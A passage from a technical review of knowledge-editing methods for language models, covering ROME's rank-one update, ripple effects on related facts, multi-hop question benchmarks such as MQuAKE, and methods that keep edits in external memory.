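As a remedy, they also tried penalising the model during the update for changing its answers to a small set of popular questions. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the average flip rate from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent. Protecting random facts instead lowered it to 74.7 per cent, and protecting rare ones to 71.6. The choice of facts therefore makes a difference, but about two thirds of the answers still flipped even when popular facts were protected.

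Some of this damage probably does not travel along links between facts. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues applied 100 edits from CounterFact together and asked questions that shared no person, place or thing with any of them. Without protection, the same Qwen model got 89.9 per cent of these wrong, having answered all of them correctly before. The main experiments included a check on 50 unrelated questions to rule out a general collapse, but the further test shows that the method can also damage facts unconnected to the edits. Gemma lost 76.5 per cent on that test but only 9.3 per cent after 100 edits from MQuAKE, so the damage also depends heavily on the model and the edits. Zhang and colleagues used a single fine-tuning method with fixed settings, and other ways of editing may behave differently.

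## Rank-one weight edits: what decides how far a change spreads

ROME damaged many facts about an edited subject and missed many that should have changed. Its arithmetic helps explain both failures and is easy to follow, because ROME changes one matrix with one formula. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a theory about where models store facts, not as a practical tool.

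### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. In each layer, a part called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward part then takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W.

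Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of key-value pairs. The input vector k is a key, and the output vector Wk is its value. On this view, the key for "Lionel Messi" retrieves a vector containing what the model has learned about him. If the columns of a matrix K are all the keys and the columns of V are their values, training has found the W that brings WK as close as possible to V.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested which layers matter for recalling facts, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Adding noise to the vectors for the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27 to about 8.5 per cent. The experiment then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. Restoring the vector for the last token of the name at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token raised it by up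 to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6. The paper concludes that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

### The update

For the edit (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami), ROME works in three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end with "Lionel Messi", record the key at the last token of the name each time, and take the average, k\*.
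2. Find the value. Search for a vector v\* that makes the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to the way the model completes "Lionel Messi is a", so that he remains a footballer. No weights have changed yet.
3. Replace W with a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\*.

Infinitely many matrices would do for step 3. ROME uses the one that keeps ŴK as close as possible to V, so that the other pairs change little in total:

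Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- Wk\* is the old value, so v\* − Wk\* is the shift that the edit needs.
- C = KKᵀ measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Nobody can list all of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text and call it the covariance.
- Λ is the needed shift, scaled so that Ŵk\* comes out as exactly v\*.
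- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

Because W already fits the old pairs as well as possible, WC = VKᵀ. Minimising the same error under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*, using a Lagrange multiplier Λ, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the formula. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which is called a rank-one matrix and gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

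The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For a key k, the output moves by

(Ŵ − W)k = s(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s(k) is the share of the edit that reaches k. It depends only on the two keys and C. Relations, objects and rules such as "a player competes in his club's league" do not appear in its formula.

### An example in two dimensions

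Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each and that C and W are both the identity matrix, so every key is its own value before the edit. Messi's key is (1, 0) and his new value should be (0, 1), so the edit must shift his value by (−1, 1). Kylian Mbappé, who stayed in Paris when Messi left in 2023, has the key (0.8, 0.6), and the club Inter Miami has the key (0, 1).

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the edit |
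|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Kylian Mbappé | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| Inter Miami | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Mbappé's value moves by 0.8 of the edit, although his club should stay the same. Whether the model now places him in Miami depends on how later layers read the new value. Inter Miami's value does not move, because its key is orthogonal to Messi's, yet the edit entails that the club's squad now includes Messi. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits to real models also work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

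The covariance is meant to limit the damage. In the example, a sample containing the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each gives the identity matrix. Adding four keys at (0.8, 0.6), for four players like Mbappé, reduces each player's share of the edit from 0.8 to 0.33, but Inter Miami's share goes from 0 to −0.79, so its value moves a long way in the opposite direction. This result is better by ROME's criterion because the sum of squared disturbances to the five other pairs falls from 2.56 to 1.05. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it can keep keys from interfering like this much more easily, but the criterion is the same sum.

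GPT models read from left to right, so the vector at the end of "Lionel Messi" cannot depend on the words that follow. "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born in" therefore produce the same key at that token, and the layer returns v\* for both. After the edit, the model's answers about his birthplace and league depend on what the search in step 2 put into v\*, but that search checked only his club and his general description. This probably contributes to ROME's low scores on RippleEdits.

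Some consequences follow from v\*. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. These details fit the edit but were fabricated, and Meng and colleagues warn that the model will generate plausible claims with no basis in evidence.

ROME protected other subjects fairly well when it made a single edit. Meng and colleagues applied 7,500 edits from CounterFact to GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and tested other subjects that shared the old object, such as the Champs-Élysées after an edit moving the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. The model gave the right object a higher probability than the new one in 75.4 per cent of these tests, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the figure was only 40.4 per cent.

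### MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit

MEMIT extends the same calculation to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. MEND trains a second network to convert the change ordinary fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions that the keys of known facts hardly use.

AlphaEdit provably keeps the outputs exactly the same for the keys of the facts to preserve. It collects these keys in a matrix K₀ and multiplies the update Δ by a matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. In practice, Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia triplets and count a direction as unused when the sampled keys have only very small components along it.

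The proof covers only the sampled keys. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same specificity for AlphaEdit, 69.0 per cent. They also found that performance stayed stable through 3,000 successive edits and declined after about 5,000. The original ROME and MEMIT methods both include a term that protects other facts, although Suresh and Hariharan describe them as having none. The simplified formula they print for ROME does lack this term, because it leaves out the covariance.

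Such a guarantee also protects facts that should change. If the sample contains a triplet about Inter Miami's squad, AlphaEdit keeps the squad as it was before Messi arrived. Excluding those facts from K₀ would require identifying which facts depend on the edit, and random sampling does not do this.

### How far this resembles minimal change

Much like Winslett's minimal change, ROME makes the required change and otherwise preserves as much as possible. But Winslett compared sets of facts, whereas ROME minimises a distance between the old and new weight matrices. The covariance C makes changes count more in directions that the stored keys use heavily. When C is the identity, the distance is the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights.

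Because each disturbance is squared, a hundred shifts of 0.1 add as much to the total as one shift of 1, so the best matrix may slightly disturb many unrelated facts. Minimal change in logic would exclude all of these changes as unnecessary.

ROME's formula also gives no sign of ambiguity, because it returns exactly one matrix whenever C has an inverse. In the lamp circuit, closing a switch left two minimal results, and logicians learned from the tie that they needed causal information. If a ROME edit makes Carminowe the brother of Prince, any change in the model's answers about either man's mother comes from v\* and the positions of the keys.

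The similarity between ROME and Winslett's definition does not extend to constraints. In Winslett's definition, every candidate state must satisfy the constraints, so closing the switch has to change something else, possibly the wrong thing. ROME has only one condition, Ŵk\* = v\*. A matrix satisfies it equally well if the edited model's outputs place Messi in both Miami and Ligue 1. Someone could add the league as another key-value pair, but they would then have to list indirect effects by hand for each edit.

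Lifschitz proposed that some facts have more inertia than others. The covariance in a rank-one edit loosely resembles this, because it protects heavily used directions more strongly. But Lifschitz ranked facts by how they depend on one another, whereas the covariance only reflects how often the sampled text uses a direction.

### Gradient similarity

The formula describes one layer, but an answer depends on all of them. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that covers the whole model, based on the gradient of each fact. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much a small increase in that parameter would raise the probability of the fact's answer. When two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that makes one answer more likely tends to make the other more likely too. The measure is the cosine of the angle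 between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Gradient similarity is closely related to the two-dimensional example. For a single matrix and a single token, the gradient is a column g multiplied by the row kᵀ, where k is the token's key and g is the direction in which the output must move to favour the answer. The cosine between two such gradients is the product of the cosine between the keys and the cosine between the g vectors. Gradient similarity therefore also depends on whether the two answers require the output to move in similar directions.

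Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, using edits from RippleEdits. For related facts that should change, similarity to the edited fact correlated with how well the model answered after the edit, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation. These results are only correlational, and the data points fall into two clusters, which a single coefficient describes poorly.

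Three failures are more informative than the averages. In each, the edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria:

- Negation. Given "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", both models still answered "Syria". The gradients of the original sentence and its negation were very similar, and the probabilities of the two rose almost in step.
- Over-spreading. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model also answered "Syria". As an answer to this question, "Syria" had a gradient much closer to that of the edit than "Arabic" did.
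- Other languages. Edits to Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, mostly failed to carry over from one language to the other, and the gradient similarities were near zero.

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to very low similarity. This fits the edits across languages, but in the negation results the similarity was high, and the change spread to a sentence where it was wrong. Gradient similarity was therefore high between a sentence and its negation, which contradict each other, and low between a sentence and its translation, which mean the same thing. It predicts where a change will spread, but not whether the change should spread there.

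### Spread between unrelated facts

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits mainly disturb facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact, even when no path connects them in a knowledge graph. They reduced this damage by retraining the model on the facts that had changed most. But they count every change outside the edit itself as damage, so their repair could also undo correct changes, such as an update to Messi's league.

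CLaRE, the measure of overlapping activity that Baser and colleagues published in March 2026, is the cosine between the vectors that two facts produce at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers thought to store facts. They edited three models with five methods and compared CLaRE with gradient similarity on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations, over the five methods, with the change in the log-probability of the other fact's original answer:

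| Model | Gradient similarity | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

CLaRE's correlations are high, probably in part because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance. Such a selection tends to give higher correlations than a random one. They also measured only the size of each change, so CLaRE does not show whether a fact moved to its correct new answer or to nonsense.

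If an edit spreads according to how similar facts are inside the model, that would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found damage at every distance in their graph of facts. Facts that are far apart in the graph may still be similar inside the model.

### When close coupling lowers the wanted spread

It would be convenient if facts that should change together always had similar keys. An editor could then accept some damage to neighbouring facts in return for better spread. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026) tested whether the two go together. For each edit in a set from RippleEdits, the study built one group of facts that should change and another that should stay, edited GPT-J with five methods, and counted what happened:

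| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay but changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

PMET also edits located layers, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph to include related facts. The rates come from newly built groups of facts and are not comparable with the original RippleEdits scores. AlphaEdit, which has a proof about preserving facts, did the most damage of the five. GLAME did best on both measures, which suggests that information about how facts are connected helps, though one comparison on one model is weak evidence.

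The study then divided the edits into three equal groups by how close the keys of the neighbouring facts were to the edited key. The closer the keys were, the more the edit damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Edits were best at updating the facts that should change when the keys were moderately close, and success could fall when they were very close. Damage was also greater when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to one another, with no comparable improvement in the wanted changes.

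The fall at high closeness occurs because a matrix can only separate two outputs by stretching the difference between their keys. The keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 0.63 apart, so if their new values must be 2 apart, the matrix has to stretch that difference more than threefold. Closer keys need a greater stretch for the same separation. Messi's club and league both have to change, but to different answers, and pushing both towards "Inter Miami" is the same mistake as when a model gave "Syria" as DiCaprio's language.

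Similar gradients, by contrast, were associated with more wanted change for most methods and were less strongly linked to damage. This agrees with Qin and colleagues. But the neighbourhoods occurred naturally, and nobody varied the closeness of keys experimentally, so some other property of closely coupled facts could explain the results.

### Old facts that survive an edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that an edit mostly suppresses the old value, whereas the key-value account implies that the edit overwrites it. Using models edited with ROME or MEMIT, they trained a single mask, which sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, to work across thousands of different edits. The training objective favoured making the old answer more likely than the new one while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behaviour close to the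 original.

The mask removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the layer's weights. On 1,700 edits not used to train it, it made the model prefer the old answer again in 68 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the method and the model. One fixed mask cannot contain the old answers to 1,700 questions it was never trained on, so those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. The test edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

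In GPT-2 XL, ROME also made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal, and later attention layers gave that contribution most of the weight. The mask removed this effect. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so the edits largely depend on the weights the mask removes.

According to Holmov and colleagues, edits fail to reach related facts because the old knowledge is still there and the edit only stops the model from retrieving it for one subject. This is plausible, but they tested whether the edited facts could be reversed and did not measure related ones. Even erasing the old club completely would not update a league that the model had learned separately, so suppression can explain why an old answer comes back but does not fully explain why a new one is missing.

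Doyle's truth maintenance system also kept the justifications of beliefs that had gone OUT, but it recorded what depended on those beliefs, whereas a language model has no such record for a suppressed fact.

### Does the frame problem arise for neural networks?

Philosophers argued about this question long before anyone edited a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the frame problem's philosophical importance to the assumption, which many now reject, that thinking is computation over stored representations. Researchers who build robots without such representations do not encounter the logical version of the problem in their daily work. Hubert Dreyfus thought the early robots of this kind had avoided the problem without solving it. The encyclopedia also cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem can arise for neural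 networks too.

The work on weight edits supports that view in one respect. Nobody writes frame axioms for a network, since it has no formulas describing actions. But a weight matrix doesn't leave other facts unchanged by default, as a database does, because changing W for Messi changes the output for every key that is not orthogonal to his. McDermott's sleeping-dog strategy therefore can't be used. The editing method has to specify what should stay the same, and the covariance C and AlphaEdit's 100,000 triplets are used for this purpose. They are much more compact than M × N frame axioms, since C stays the same size however many facts go into it. But no fact is individually guaranteed to stay the same, except the ones AlphaEdit happens to sample.

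Fodor's version of the problem was about relevance. A robot that checks its beliefs one by one runs out of time, whereas a matrix update takes almost no compute and reaches every stored pair at once, without any search. But the update has the strongest effect on pairs with similar keys, and similar keys don't reliably mean relevant facts, as DiCaprio's negated citizenship and the Chinese translation of an English edit show. If they did, Hamlet's problem would disappear, and a network's keys might provide the kind of memory Sperber and Wilson's account relied on, which retrieves related things together.

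These results concern procedures that rewrite weights from outside, in models of at most eight billion parameters. A network that reads about Messi's move in a prompt keeps its weights and has a different task. In RippleEdits, this in-context approach preserved unrelated facts about a subject far better than ROME did. The results therefore give good support to Haselager and Van Rappard's side of the dispute on weight edits, but they provide little evidence about whether a network faces the problem when it reasons from what it has just read.

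## Two-step questions: why an edited fact is not used in reasoning

An edited model can repeat a new fact and still fail to use it. If an edit changes the British prime minister to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" *MQuAKE* (2023) built a benchmark from such questions. Each case is a chain of two to four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. Editing one or more of these facts changes the final answer.

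About 9,200 cases use false edits and 1,868 use real changes. Most later papers test on a subset of 3,000 cases with false edits. The facts come from Wikidata and cover only 37 relations. A language model wrote three versions of each question, and an edited model passes a case if it answers any version correctly.

After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly, down from 40.5 per cent before the edits. Ordinary slips in recall do not explain the low score. If the model recalled every fact in a chain as reliably as the edited ones, and its errors were independent, it would get about 60 per cent of even the four-step questions right.

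### Errors in the benchmark

Those figures include a correction that the benchmark's team made in 2024. The change was small, as *MQuAKE* originally reported 43.4 per cent before editing and 7.6 per cent after. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then reported many more errors.

Most of these problems arise when a test applies the edits from several cases together. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship. When all 3,000 cases are edited, 998 depend on a fact that another case has changed. If a test applies 100 of the real changes and also asks the unedited questions, 76 per cent of the cases have this problem. The original evaluation did not ask the unedited questions.

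In 672 of the 3,000 cases, every version of the question leaves out part of the chain. One question was meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every version is only about Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer is irrelevant.

Zhong and colleagues fixed these errors and retested two methods that keep edits in a memory outside the model. With 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo's score rose only from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent, while the score of their own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1 to 57.4 per cent. The faulty labels had made GWalk score much lower than it should have.

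ROME's score remains low after accounting for the problems the audit found. It was measured with the edits of one case applied at a time, so edits from other cases could not interfere. Even if ROME failed all 672 incomplete questions, leaving them out would raise its score only to about 10 per cent.

### One question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside models as they completed sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, but finding it requires an intermediate name, John Lennon, which is not in the sentence. They excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono.

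To find out what a vector contained, they copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is at that position. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector held enough information to identify him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, questions that the model answered correctly typically went as follows:

1. Around layer 9, the vector at "Imagine" identifies John Lennon.
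2. In the middle layers, this information moves to the last word, "is".
3. Around layer 14, the vector at "is" identifies Yoko Ono. Later layers make the name the most probable next word.

They also found that when the model could answer each step separately but got the two-step question wrong, the intermediate name first appeared around layer 12 on average. A late first step leaves fewer layers for the second. Thielscher's procedure for the lamp circuit could keep applying rules until it finished, but a model that answers directly has a fixed number of layers.

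Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the remaining layers again. This gave the model more layers to work with and corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers. The figure is an upper limit because an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The evidence for the route is also incomplete, because in Llama 3 8B the method found the intermediate entity at the end of the first step in only 46 per cent of the correctly answered questions. The model may have reached the other answers by a different route, or the method may have missed the entity.

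Changing the intermediate entity gives stronger evidence. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". At the last word, they replaced the representation of France with that of China, which should change the answer to renminbi. Such replacements worked in 85 per cent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "official currency" with "capital", worked in about 56 per cent.

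### Why the position of an edit matters

Suppose someone uses ROME to change John Lennon's spouse by editing layer 5. When a prompt names Lennon, the model forms the key for his name at that layer, and the edited matrix returns the new value. But in the sentence about "Imagine", the model identifies Lennon only around layer 9, after the edited matrix, and the later layers can still supply Yoko Ono. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) similarly found that multi-step questions draw on deeper feed-forward layers than direct questions.

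An edit in a late layer has the opposite weakness. If it changes who performed "Imagine", the model may have already identified the performer before reaching the edit.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested both predictions by placing ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to rephrased direct questions about the edited fact and to two-step questions that use it:

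| Edited layer | Direct, edited fact is step 1 | Two-step, edited fact is step 1 | Direct, edited fact is step 2 | Two-step, edited fact is step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Edits to early layers work better when the edited fact is step 1, and edits to late layers work better when it is step 2, as the layer account predicts. Late edits have this advantage on step 2 even though they work much less well when the wording changes. When the edited fact is step 2, the two-step score is about a twentieth of the direct score at layer 5, but more than a third of it at layer 20.

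Copying the edit into six layers makes it available at more points and raises the score for step 2 tenfold. But specificity on CounterFact falls from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, which is far too low for most uses.

The order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation, because even an edit at layer 5, which is in a good position for step 1, often fails. The model recalled the edited fact 92.5 per cent of the time and the other fact 90.8 per cent of the time, yet it answered only 28.3 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. One reason is that the edit makes the model too likely to output the edited fact's object. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. The edited model that gave "Syria" as Leonardo DiCaprio's language made a similar error. When He and colleagues blocked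 the intermediate answer, the edited model's correct answers rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model's rose only from 121 to 125.

### Training the model to use the edit

Yao and colleagues used the layer account to design an editing method, CaKE. For each edit, another language model generates short exercises that require the new fact. Suppose the edit makes somebody a citizen of Japan. In one exercise, the model reads a description of three people in red, blue and green clothes and has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who that is before it can use the edited fact, so the fact must be available in later layers. Another exercise uses the edited fact in the first step. Given that a book covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, the model has to find the page that covers the person's country.

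CaKE then trains the model on these exercises with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the existing ones and trains only those. The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises do not give away the answers to the test questions. On MQuAKE's false edits, the scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Method | Single steps | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% |
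| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| LoRA on the edited facts alone | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, LoRA trained on the edited facts alone reached 53.2 per cent and CaKE reached 65.4 per cent. For real changes, the two were closer still, at 90.6 and 94.6 per cent. So part of the gap seems to come from the small models that most editing papers use.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, try to find the route itself and train only the parts of the model on it. Their method, MCircKE, takes a multi-step prompt, such as one asking who is head of state in the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, and a second prompt that replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. It estimates how much each connection inside the model contributes to the difference between the two answers. The few thousand connections that contribute most form a subnetwork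 called a circuit. MCircKE applies LoRA only to the parts of the model in this circuit, using the edited fact alone as training data.

| Model | Parameters | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

The choice of which connections to train matters. In a separate test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7 per cent on multi-step questions, while training an equal number of random connections gave 15.1 per cent and training the feed-forward parts alone gave 26.0 per cent. But MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrinks from 15 points on the smallest model to 3 on the largest. Zhao and colleagues also tested only single edits.

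MCircKE also benefits from information that an ordinary user would lack. It finds the circuit by joining the facts of a chain into one prompt, so whoever makes the edit must already know a chain that later questions will use. This is close to listing an action's indirect effects by hand. Zhao and colleagues found that the circuits for different facts overlap far more than expected by chance, so it may be possible to reuse circuits, but the researchers have not yet tried this.

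### Keeping edits outside the model

MeLLo, which appeared together with MQuAKE, leaves the weights unchanged and stores every edit as a sentence in a separate memory. To answer a multi-step question, it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes the next sub-question, such as "Which club does Messi play for?"
2. It gives a provisional answer from its own knowledge, "Paris Saint-Germain".
3. A search program finds the stored edit most similar to the sub-question.
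4. The model decides whether that edit contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the new answer, "Inter Miami", and continues from there.

This avoids the problem with layers, because each intermediate answer becomes part of the text. But the model has to follow the procedure, and Yao and colleagues found that their model often did not. MeLLo scored 16.1 per cent with Llama 3 8B, which partly reflects how well a small model keeps to a format.

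GWalk stores edits as triplets and searches by subject and relation. To find the country of Messi's club, it would look up (Messi, team), find Inter Miami, and then look up (Inter Miami, country). If nobody had edited that fact, the model itself would supply the country. Because the entries are exact, the search is less likely to return an unrelated edit.

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gathers facts that the edit may affect by taking a small graph of facts around the edit from an outside knowledge graph and adding related facts that the model already holds. Given the question, a language model then writes a rule for which of these facts to change, keep or remove. A separate planner divides the question into steps. For each step, EchoEdit gets one answer from the graph and another from a model that has the edited fact in its prompt. If the two answers differ, another component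 chooses between them.

With Llama 3.1 8B, EchoEdit correctly answered 68.6 per cent of the questions about MQuAKE's false edits and 89.4 per cent of those about real changes. MeLLo scored 11.6 and 58.9 per cent, and the weight-editing method MEMIT scored 7.1 and 45.3 per cent. Without the graph, EchoEdit's scores fell to 32.8 and 41.9 per cent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about EchoEdit. First, it draws on Wikidata, which is also the source of MQuAKE's facts. Zhong and colleagues had already warned that this overlap might give some earlier methods an advantage specific to the benchmark. Second, a language model generates the rules, and nobody checks them. In one example, an edit changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, and the generated rule makes him American as well. That is right for Hawaii, but many countries do not grant citizenship to everyone born there.

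### Deriving consequences now or later

CaKE and the outside memories both leave most consequences to be worked out when somebody asks a question. The alternative is to derive the consequences during the edit and store them too. Messi's new league, country and teammates would then be available without further reasoning.

The difficulty is that an edit has so many consequences. Zhong and colleagues give the extreme example of asking which car the wife of the owner of Messi's club took to school in the 1980s. Nobody would derive the answer in advance. When Messi next changed clubs, new consequences would have to be derived and the old ones removed. Doyle's system could withdraw the old ones because it stored their justifications, but a plain list of derived facts would still place Messi in Major League Soccer after he had left.

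Storing only the edits saves this work, much as the "sleeping dog" strategy does, but answering each question then takes more computation. MeLLo has to run a search and generate several pieces of text for every step. Putting all the edits into the prompt avoids the search, but two methods that did so ran out of memory when Zhong and colleagues gave them thousands of edits.

The search can also retrieve an unrelated edit. Zhong and colleagues found that this often happened when a question needed a fact that nobody had changed. When every case in one test set was edited, *PokeMQA* (2023), another method that stores edits outside the model, correctly answered only 1.6 per cent of the unedited questions with Vicuna 7B, though 69.8 per cent with Mistral 7B. So leaving the weights alone does not guarantee specificity.

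When the search misses an edit, the model falls back on its weights, which still contain the old fact. The model can also fail when the search succeeds. Suppose the memory contains Messi's move and the question is "Which league does Messi play in?" The question does not mention a club, so the model may treat it as a single step and answer "Ligue 1". The search may return the edit about Inter Miami, but the model can detect the conflict only if it also considers which league Inter Miami plays in. MQuAKE rarely tests this because its questions are meant to spell out their steps, but RippleEdits does in its questions about logical generalization. EchoEdit averaged about 53 per cent across all of RippleEdits' tests, well below its results on MQuAKE.

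For long chains, deriving the answer at question time seems clearly better, since nobody can store every possible chain. For close and predictable consequences such as the league, there is a good case for updating them at the same time as the edited fact, because the model may have learned the old league as a separate fact. The editing method would then need to record what each updated fact depends on.

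### Does reasoning before answering close the gap?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This should help, because once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is in the text. The second step then becomes a direct question about Lennon, and the model can use an edit made in layer 5. Most experiments on layers deliberately prevented this by making the model answer immediately.

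Results from two editing methods support the idea. In tests by Shi and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, DecKER scored 58.2 per cent on false edits and EditCoT scored 35.2, compared with 7.1 for MEMIT. DecKER plans the reasoning with the facts masked and then adds the edited knowledge, and EditCoT also uses written reasoning. Unlike MEMIT, both methods also leave the weights unchanged, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The models tested are small, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes in planning the steps.

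Models that write out their reasoning can fail in new ways after an edit. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images and text. After edits with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (which edits later layers), none of its outputs kept the required format of reasoning followed by an answer. An in-context edit preserved the format in 85.5 per cent of outputs, but the model could then reject the edit in its reasoning. Given a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university and an edit calling it Brasenose College, Oxford, the model recognised the building and kept its original answer. On rephrased questions with a different image of the same subject, the model based 57.2 per cent of its answers on the in-context edit in ordinary cases, but 10.8 per cent when the image contradicted the edit.

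Huang and colleagues trained a model to look up edits and give them priority over what it sees. In multi-step questions, it used the edited entity as an intermediate step 96.9 per cent of the time. But when they gave it an irrelevant edit alongside a question about an image, the edit affected its reasoning or answer in about a third of cases. The conflicts they tested involve photographs, so the results are only indirect evidence about text-only models.

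It is also debatable whether the model was wrong about the library, since the edit was false and the photograph was good evidence against it. A model that reasons can compare an edit with everything else it has learned, which helps when somebody enters a false fact by mistake. But this hinders editing when the fact is new and true, because most of what the model learned in training will support the old answer.

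## An edited model against a Bayesian reasoner: what a correct edit would imply

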